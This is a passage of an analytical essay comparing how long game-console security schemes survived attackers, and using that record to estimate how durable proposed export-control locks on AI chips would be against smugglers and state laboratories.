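| Xbox Series | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes | 44 |
| Switch 2 | Yes | Not known | At least 1 | None documented | No | 16 |

The four consoles with two barriers lasted a median of 41 months, and the other seven lasted a median of 13. When each of the four is compared with each of the seven, the console with two barriers lasted longer in 27 of 28 pairs. The exception is the PlayStation 5, which lasted two months less than the PlayStation 4. Only two of the 330 ways to pick four consoles out of eleven give a result at least this strong, so chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time.

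The main count cannot directly support the idea that extra layers of defence make a console's security last longer. For the PlayStation 5, the Xbox One and the Xbox Series, the count ended when attackers took over a kernel. Attackers would reach the hypervisor only after that, so it could hardly have delayed them, except by making the console look less worth attacking.

The strict count is more informative because it shows how long the second barrier lasted after the first was broken. Attackers needed another 24 months to reach the PlayStation 5's hypervisor and another 20 to take full control of the Xbox One. They have not taken full control of the Xbox Series in the 29 months since the 2024 attack. A hypervisor therefore seems to add about two years, though this estimate is based on only three cases. The 20 months on the Xbox One may understate how much protection its hypervisor gave, since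 Gaasedelen bypassed it by attacking the boot ROM.

The PlayStation 3 fits the pattern less well. It nominally had two barriers, but Sony's Linux option let any owner run code just above the hypervisor, so Hotz had to get past only one.

The quality of the barriers matters as well as their number. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) complain that researchers often cite game console modchips as a reason to develop new ways of detecting tampering, but rarely discuss implementation errors or security architecture. The console breaks support this complaint, since a sensor that detected an altered circuit board would not have fixed the Wii's faulty text comparison or Sony's repeated random number.

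### Fault injection as a test of design

The Xbox One and the Xbox Series are the only two of the eleven consoles coded as built to resist fault injection, and they lasted longest. Two consoles picked at random would be the two longest-lasting about 2% of the time (1 in 55). But the same attack broke both, so they are closer to one case than two. Counting them as one leaves ten cases, and a case picked at random would be the longest-lasting about 10% of the time.

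The 2024 attack used an app and a flaw in Windows, also without fault injection. Of the eleven first breaks, only the PlayStation 3's clearly depended on disturbing the hardware while it ran, though the Wii's nearly did. Better protection against fault injection would not have delayed the first break on the other consoles, because attackers had an easier route.

Resistance to glitching can make attacks on a console's start-up code much less likely to succeed. The 2011 glitch attack on the Xbox 360 worked on about one try in four. The attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM worked on about one try in ten thousand, so each try was about 2,500 times less likely to succeed.

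Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security without having to defeat some of its strongest protections. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the console's start-up code had to verify two signatures that used different mathematics, so that a weakness in one method would not be enough. The chip also used error-correcting codes to protect instructions as it fetched them. Gaasedelen took control before the signature checks began, so adding more signatures would have made no difference. The measures that slowed Gaasedelen were those that hid the chip's progress or limited what a single successful glitch could reach.

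The evidence that later Xbox models are more secure is weaker than it sounds. The 2024 attack reached the Xbox One S, Xbox One X and Xbox Series, although *The Xbox One's 13-year security run ends in a shower of sparks* credits Microsoft with improving their security and calls them fully unbreakable to date. Their boot ROMs have no public break, but nobody has described a serious attempt on them either, so a table of dates can't show whether they are secure or just untested.

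### Testing the Linux claim on later consoles

fail0verflow argued in 2010 that the PlayStation 3 had lasted because skilled hackers could already run Linux on it. The claim had a clear motive behind it, since GamesIndustry.biz reported that the group cited the loss of Linux as its reason for attacking. If it is right in general, consoles that shut out hobbyists should fall sooner, and Linux should be among the first things that attackers run on them.

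The Switch fits well with the idea that consoles last longer when their makers let hobbyists run Linux. Nintendo offered hobbyists nothing, and hackers had Linux running within 11 months. The PlayStation 4 fits in part. Sony had dropped the Linux option, and fail0verflow demonstrated Linux on the console in month 25. The group's *Console Hacking 2015* slides show that it had by then changed more than 7,000 lines of the Linux kernel to suit the machine, so it plainly cared about running Linux. But the PlayStation 4 lasted almost twice as long as the Wii U, which was just as closed.

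The PlayStation 5 fits poorly with the idea that a console lasts longer if it officially runs Linux. It had no official way to run Linux, and its first break came in month 23. That attack gave owners a developers' menu and a way to install copied games, but a public Linux loader took until month 65. By then, people who wanted Linux had cheap alternatives, so they had less reason to attack the console.

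The Xbox One never officially ran Linux, but its developer mode gave hobbyists much of what they wanted. If that mode counts, the PlayStation 3, Xbox One and Xbox Series were the only three consoles that officially let owners run their own software before the first break, and they were also the three that lasted longest. There are 165 ways to choose three consoles from eleven, so a random choice would pick the three longest-lasting ones less than 1% of the time.

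The timing weakens this result. Microsoft introduced developer mode at least 26 months after the Xbox One's launch, and every console that never had an outlet had been broken by month 25. The Xbox One had therefore outlasted all of them, perhaps by only one month, before developer mode existed. The 2024 attack also gave owners roughly what developer mode already did. One of its developers, quoted by De Meo, pointed out that it took over the same environment. So at least two capable people were willing to attack a console that already had an outlet.

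The Linux claim holds up best when limited to some attackers. Allowing Linux on a console removes one reason to attack it, as Steil had argued about the original Xbox, but does little to deter people who want copied games or want to break the security for its own sake.

Taking an outlet away can also create legal problems. PS3 owners sued Sony over the removal of Linux, and a transcript of fail0verflow's Chaos Communication Congress talk, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), became an exhibit in the case, Ventura v. Sony.

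### The Xbox One: good design or little demand?

The closest thing to a controlled comparison supporting the case for good design is between the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One. They launched in the same month, used main chips from AMD, and ran operating systems adapted from ordinary computers. The PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor, and attackers broke its kernel in 25 months. The Xbox One had a hypervisor, separate virtual machines, keys that changed with each software version, and a security processor that attackers had to contend with.

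Hackers found a browser flaw in 2017, gained administrator accounts in 2018 and kept publishing partial results after that, but none of this gave them control of the console in its normal mode. The number of attempts suggests that the console's security didn't last merely because hackers weren't interested.

Low demand for a hack could explain the same dates. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* reports that parts of the community saw hacking the console as unnecessary because of developer mode. A Hacker News commenter doubted that the Xbox One had any notable exclusive games, which would reduce demand because pirates can usually copy the PC edition more easily. The console also sold about half as many units as the PlayStation 4. Low sales are the weakest part of this argument, since the original Xbox, the Wii U and the Switch 2 all sold far fewer units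 than the Xbox One and were broken within 16 months of launch.

The flaw used in the 2024 attack is better evidence that low demand for a hack helped the Xbox One stay secure. The flaw had been in Windows 10 since the first version in 2015. If the Xbox One inherited it equally early, its app system was exploitable for most of a decade, and the only obstacle in the design was getting code to run inside an app. In that case, either nobody capable looked hard enough, or whoever found the flaw didn't disclose it.

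The time from launch to first break doesn't separate these explanations, because it includes any time when nobody was working on breaking the console. The time attackers spent on successful projects is a better guide to how hard a console was to break.

| Attack | Time spent before it worked |
|---|---|
| Original Xbox, hidden key (2002) | 3 weeks of spare time |
| Wii U, private break (2012) | Under 31 days |
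| Xbox 360, hypervisor (2025) | About 2½ months |
| Switch 2, operating system (2026) | About 2 weeks, with an AI coding agent |
| Xbox One, boot ROM (2026) | About 2 years |

These projects were very different. Gaasedelen was new to fault injection and chose the hardest target on the console, while the Wii U's attackers already knew the Wii. Miceli had also searched the Xbox 360's hypervisor many years earlier without success. Still, the Xbox One took about ten times as long as the next hardest project. Lack of demand cannot explain this, because Gaasedelen was working on it the whole time.

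The console's boot ROM probably lasted 148 months mostly because it was hard to break, although somebody who had started in 2014 might have finished years earlier. The app system probably lasted 128 months at least partly because few people wanted what it offered.

The distinction is also not clear-cut, because Microsoft may have intended developer mode to reduce demand for hacks. If so, the mode was a part of the security design that worked outside the chip.

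Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two:

- Records of failed projects, with the people and hours involved. Many long failures on the Xbox One would support design, and a near absence of attempts would support demand.
- Microsoft's log of privately reported flaws. If researchers regularly found serious holes before 2024, the console was less secure than its public record suggests.
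- An experiment in which equally skilled teams got the same money and time to attack an Xbox One and a PlayStation 4 on their launch software, without using anything published since. This would hold demand constant.
- What happens to the Xbox Series. Gaasedelen's talk has given attackers a method and a reason to look at newer models. A quick break would suggest that people had simply not been trying.

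The PlayStation 5 partly tests whether design or demand matters more, because it is the only console with two barriers and no outlet for hobbyists. It should have lasted about as long as the other two-barrier consoles if design mattered most, or about as long as the other closed consoles if demand did. In the main count it was broken after 23 months, which places it among the closed consoles. In the strict count it lasted 47 months, longer than the PlayStation 3. As with the Xbox One, demand seems to explain more about how long the first layer lasted, and design more about the deeper layers.

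### Eleven consoles, but fewer than eleven cases

As with the survival curve, the calculations above treat every console as a separate trial, so the small probabilities are too small.

Other consoles besides the two Xboxes with the Windows flaw also shared parts. Lapse worked on both the PlayStation 4 and the PlayStation 5 because Sony had reused the flawed kernel code. Browser attacks on the PlayStation 4 and the Switch both used WebKit. AMD designed the main chips of four of the eleven consoles with Sony or Microsoft, and those four lasted between 23 and 128 months before their first break, so having the same chip supplier did not determine how long they lasted.

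Makers also learn from their own failures. After the original Xbox, Microsoft insisted that its next chip supplier share its intellectual property, partly so that Microsoft could build the security system into the processor. Intel would not agree, according to Copetti, and Microsoft chose another supplier. The Xbox One lasted 128 months partly because Microsoft had learned from the security failures of 2002, 2006 and 2011.

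Prado describes a pattern in which a maker relies on obscurity or hard-to-get hardware, and somebody then works out how it functions and finds a way round it. Attackers, like makers, carry what they learn from one console to the next. Members of fail0verflow, for example, worked on the Wii, the PlayStation 3, the Wii U and the PlayStation 4 in turn. Because what makers learn lengthens a later console's life and what attackers learn shortens it, dates alone cannot show how much either side improved.

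The most cautious approach treats each maker as one case. Nintendo's median time to break is 13 months, Sony's is 25 and Microsoft's is 28.5. Their median prices, using the most expensive models, are $425, $620 and about $637, which puts the makers in the same order. But three makers can come in only six orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

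## What the record can say about locks on AI chips

Data centres train and run AI models on specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, and the United States restricts sales of these chips to China. Large-scale smuggling undermines those restrictions, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. A lock on the chip would go wherever the chip went, and it would share many parts with a console's lock, including signature checks at start-up and blocks on reverting to old software.

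### What the locks would do

The mildest proposal is a chip that reports where it is. Owners could use such reports to show that their chips had not gone to a banned buyer, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests. One way to check a report is to time the chip's reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after t seconds is at most

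d = ct / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

A renewable licence goes further. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a security module that stops the chip from working unless it has up-to-date firmware (the chip's built-in software) and a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of these checks across each chip, so that an attacker would have no single point to target.

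The most ambitious designs control what the chip computes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a second processor that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, such as a limit on total computation. A sealed enclosure protects both processors. If somebody tampers with it, the system wipes its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

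A console can check signatures without storing a secret, but a chip that reports on itself must store the private key it uses to sign its reports. Anyone who extracts that key can forge the reports. If every chip has a different key, the thief can impersonate only one chip, whereas the key from one original Xbox worked on all of them.

### What American law may require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover only the mildest of these ideas. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department a year to require some way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic on-site audits" would be enough, so a chip could comply without any lock. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft avoided mandatory kill switches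 and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

The Act was not law in early December 2026, but its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House and a Senate committee had passed separate versions of that bill by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for the final bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

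The chip industry's trade group called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could build the tracking feature, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Every console maker was able to build a lock, so even if Foster is right about Nvidia, we still wouldn't know how long the feature would last before someone broke it.

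### Few of the proposals use consoles as evidence

The chip proposals take most of their precedents from phones and servers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the track record of hardware security "mixed at best" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They list failures of secure start-up on Apple, Android, SpaceX and Nvidia hardware. One of their sources for that list is Wololo, apparently the console-hacking site, but they draw no separate conclusion about consoles. Petrie and Aarne cite no console, and take their example of a start-up glitch from a Raspberry Pi microcontroller.

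*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of an Nvidia chip, cites the attacks on the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox 360 as proof that fault injection can defeat otherwise tight security. Both examples support that claim, but they don't show how long a lock lasts, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on one.

The record for phones is similar to that for the later PlayStations. CNAS, quoted by Baker and colleagues, says that iPhone jailbreaks were common in the early and middle 2010s but that the public methods now work only on phones several years behind on updates. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, doubts that this is very reassuring. Rohlf argues that a lock on AI chips resembles the locks on films and games, but that people trying to evade export controls will spend far more than anyone has spent on jailbreaking an iPhone.

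### How the two cases differ

| Factor | Consoles | AI chips | Effect on time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each test sample | $250–600 at launch | About $30,000 | Longer against hobbyists, little change against states |
| Value of a bypass | Free games | Use of a banned chip | Shorter |
| Number of units | 14 to 157 million per model | Nearly 4 million from Nvidia in 2023 | Slightly longer, if at all |
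| Attackers | Mostly one to four people | Up to thousands of specialists | Much shorter |
| Legal outlet | Sometimes | None for a banned buyer | Shorter |
| Physical access | Complete | Complete, unless the owner accepts monitoring | The same or longer |
| Software updates | Owners can refuse them | An expiring licence could force them | Longer, for software flaws only |
| Inspection | None | Possible under an agreement | Longer, mainly for large-scale use |
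| Repeating the attack | One console is enough for its owner | Often thousands of chips | No delay to the first break, but a delay before it is useful |

The chip figures in the first and third rows come from Baker and colleagues. At $30,000 each, three dozen chips for destructive research would cost about $1.1 million. That would be too expensive for nearly all the people who have broken consoles, but it would be a negligible expense for a government.

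The value of a bypass rises even more from consoles to AI chips than the cost of finding one. Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost about $600, the price of the games a pirate might want. By the same reasoning, the target for a $30,000 chip would be fifty times as much. Export controls could raise that target further, since a buyer who cannot get the chip legally may value it above the list price.

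*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) credits the Xbox One's $19 developer mode with removing much of the motive for hacking the console. A seller of AI chips can't offer a similar compromise to a state that wants the computing power the lock is meant to deny it.

AI chips differ from consoles most in who might attack them. A state that openly broke an agreement might put thousands of technical experts on the task, according to Petrie and Aarne. Even one that had to hide its work could use hundreds. Companies can also assemble larger teams than any console has faced, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the deception over car emissions. States can also use methods that hobbyists mostly lack, such as stealing the keys that authorise licences, or helping to design a chip and leaving a subtle flaw in it.

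A state would also have no reason to publish a break. If a foreign laboratory secretly defeated a chip lock, the lock would still look unbroken, and nobody would be working on a repair.

Mandatory updates could help locks on AI chips last longer than console locks did. Console owners could refuse updates, but a chip with CNAS's security module would stop working without current firmware. Rohlf expects updates to be harder in practice when an adversary has the chips. An attacker who finds a flaw in the module itself may also be able to switch off the update requirement.

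The console record has no real equivalent of inspection, since an owner could solder wires to an Xbox at home without having to hide them. Under a treaty, inspectors could look for broken seals, and data centres usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne think random inspections would limit an owner to altering a few chips that could plausibly go missing. Rehman objects that the "periodic" inspections in the Act need not be random, so an owner could move the evidence out beforehand. Technicians could also disguise tampering as maintenance, because they open machines often. Meta had 466 interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, in 54 days of training one model on 16,000 chips.

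### The case for optimism: the Xbox One

The Xbox One's boot ROM lasted 148 months, even though Microsoft sold the console for $500 to people who could take it apart. An AI chip's security needs to last perhaps a third as long. No one has publicly broken the boot ROM of the later Xbox One S in about ten years. Microsoft did this on an ordinary consumer product budget. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, which is $300 to $600 on a $30,000 chip. A chip designer could therefore spend about as much on security per chip as Microsoft charged for a console.

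AI chip designers could also copy techniques that worked in consoles. Petrie and Aarne want their monitoring processor to have secure start-up, protection against rollback to older software and resistance to glitching, all of which the Xbox One had. Security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended a region of the chip used only for security. The Xbox One had a separate security processor in 2013, but Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's leading AI chips had no such region and relied on a processor with broader duties.

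This argument shows that a company can build a durable lock into a mass-produced chip. It is weaker evidence of how long the lock would last if people tried hard to break it, since the same console's app system probably lasted partly because few people wanted what it offered. AI chips are also harder to enclose. Some give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so any enclosure has to let air or liquid through.

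### The case for pessimism: no console has faced a state laboratory

One person who was new to fault injection broke the Xbox One's boot ROM, and Microsoft never designed the console to stop a well-equipped laboratory. The 148 months it lasted are therefore almost no evidence of how long it would have lasted against a team of fifty specialists with electron microscopes who started on launch day.

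Petrie and Aarne, who favour these locks, think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost of doing so for each additional chip. That cost matters because an attack that ruins half the chips it touches may be good enough for stealing secrets but useless for building a data centre.

Server hardware offers a rough check, since professionals attack it more often than they attack consoles. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's systems for protecting data in use and securing start-up. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every dedicated security module it had obtained. But four sealed security devices from IBM and Private Machines hold the highest American certification,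 and Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The four devices are specialised products that exist in small numbers, and a state that had broken one would probably keep it secret.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different attackers. The Xbox One is good evidence of how a lock would fare against smugglers, companies and small teams. But the console record gives at best an upper limit on how long a lock would last against a state that openly defies the rules.

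### An illustration with a four-year service life

The survival curve for consoles can put rough numbers on these differences, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The calculation assumes that a chip has a working life of 48 months from its model's first sale and that its lock is as durable as a console's. It uses the strict count, in which attackers must control the most privileged software. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation of chips stays useful for frontier AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so 48 months is on the short side.

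A lock would protect the chip for an average of 28 months of its 48-month working life on the strict count and 23 months on the main one, measured as the area under the curve up to month 48. Attackers would therefore have unrestricted use of the chip for roughly half its life.

Now suppose that attackers work a times as fast as the people who broke consoles, and that after finding a break they need D more months to alter enough chips. The average protection becomes

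M = D + (1/a) × ∫ S(t) dt, with the integral running from 0 to a(48 − D).

Work on the consoles suggests values for a. The Xbox One's boot ROM was broken 148 months after launch, but the work took about 24 months, a ratio of 6. The ratio is at least 13 for the Wii U and about 32 for the Switch 2. An attacker who started at launch could therefore have succeeded many times sooner than the record shows, although part of that speed came from tools and knowledge that other people had built up after launch.

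For D, take a cluster of 16,000 chips, the number Meta used for the training run with so many interruptions. If each chip needs four hours on a workbench and the attacker has 20 benches, each in use for 160 hours a month, altering all of them takes

D = 16,000 × 4 / (20 × 160) = 20 months.

The table gives the average months of protection out of 48.

| Chips to alter by hand | Months of bench work | Same speed as console attackers | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
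|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one software flaw frees them all | 0 | 28 | 12 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 29 | 14 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 34 | 22 | 15 |
| All | 20 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

The time needed to find a break provides most of the protection against slow attackers, but nearly all the protection against fast ones comes from having to repeat the attack on every chip. This supports Rohlf's view that the cost of a bypass should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Otherwise, an attacker who found a single firmware flaw could unlock all of them.

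An attacker with more money can set up more benches and alter the chips faster. With 200 benches instead of 20, altering every chip takes two months, and protection against the fastest attackers falls from 25 months to 7. Smaller projects need fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048, which 20 benches could alter in under three months. Even a few compromised chips may be enough to break rules about how people adapt or use a finished model, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

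The table is least reliable in its faster columns. About 45% of the 12-month figure comes from the part of the curve after month 47, and where that part ends depends on the Xbox One alone. The calculation also treats altered chips as useless until the whole batch is ready, although an attacker could start using the first few hundred before then.

An unfixable flaw would also cost far more in AI chips than in a console. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion. Nintendo sold a corrected Switch and left the old ones in people's homes, but a government that relied on chip locks would have to replace the flawed chips or accept that it no longer controlled them.

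### Does AI make the old times too optimistic?

AI probably speeds up the search for software flaws. Reading and testing code are most of the work of finding such flaws, and an attacker can run many AI agents at once. In the October 2026 attack on the Switch 2, an AI coding agent did much of this work, although a skilled person had to guide it.

The dates do not yet show a clear change. The Switch 2 lasted 16 months, the median for all eleven consoles. The successful attempt took only two weeks, so most of those 16 months passed before it began. AI may shorten that wait more than it shortens the work, by letting people try who could not have tried before. Between March and October 2026, attackers published new breaks of the Xbox 360, the Xbox One, the PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2. That many in eight months is unusual, but only the Xbox One and Switch 2 attacks are known to have involved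 AI tools, and the approaching release of Grand Theft Auto VI gave people another reason to attack the PlayStation 5.

Physical attacks are limited by the time it takes to test real chips. AI tools helped rehearse the attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, but finding the right instant to attack still took millions of restarts of a real chip. At one restart a second, a million restarts take 11.6 days. Better planning could reduce the number of attempts, and running several chips in parallel would divide the time, but each extra AI chip costs $30,000 and someone still has to do the soldering. In the table, AI therefore moves a lock towards the right-hand columns but not up to the first row, unless the agents find a software flaw that makes the physical work unnecessary.

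Makers can use the same agents to search their own code for flaws. With firmware that can be updated, makers and attackers will keep racing to find flaws, and neither side will win for good. Makers have to search a boot ROM before manufacture, but at a few tens of kilobytes it is small enough to search very thoroughly. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in existing AI chips, and Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia had no reward programme. Chips already in data centres are the most exposed, because their makers finished the boot ROMs before these agents existed and attackers can now use the agents to search them.
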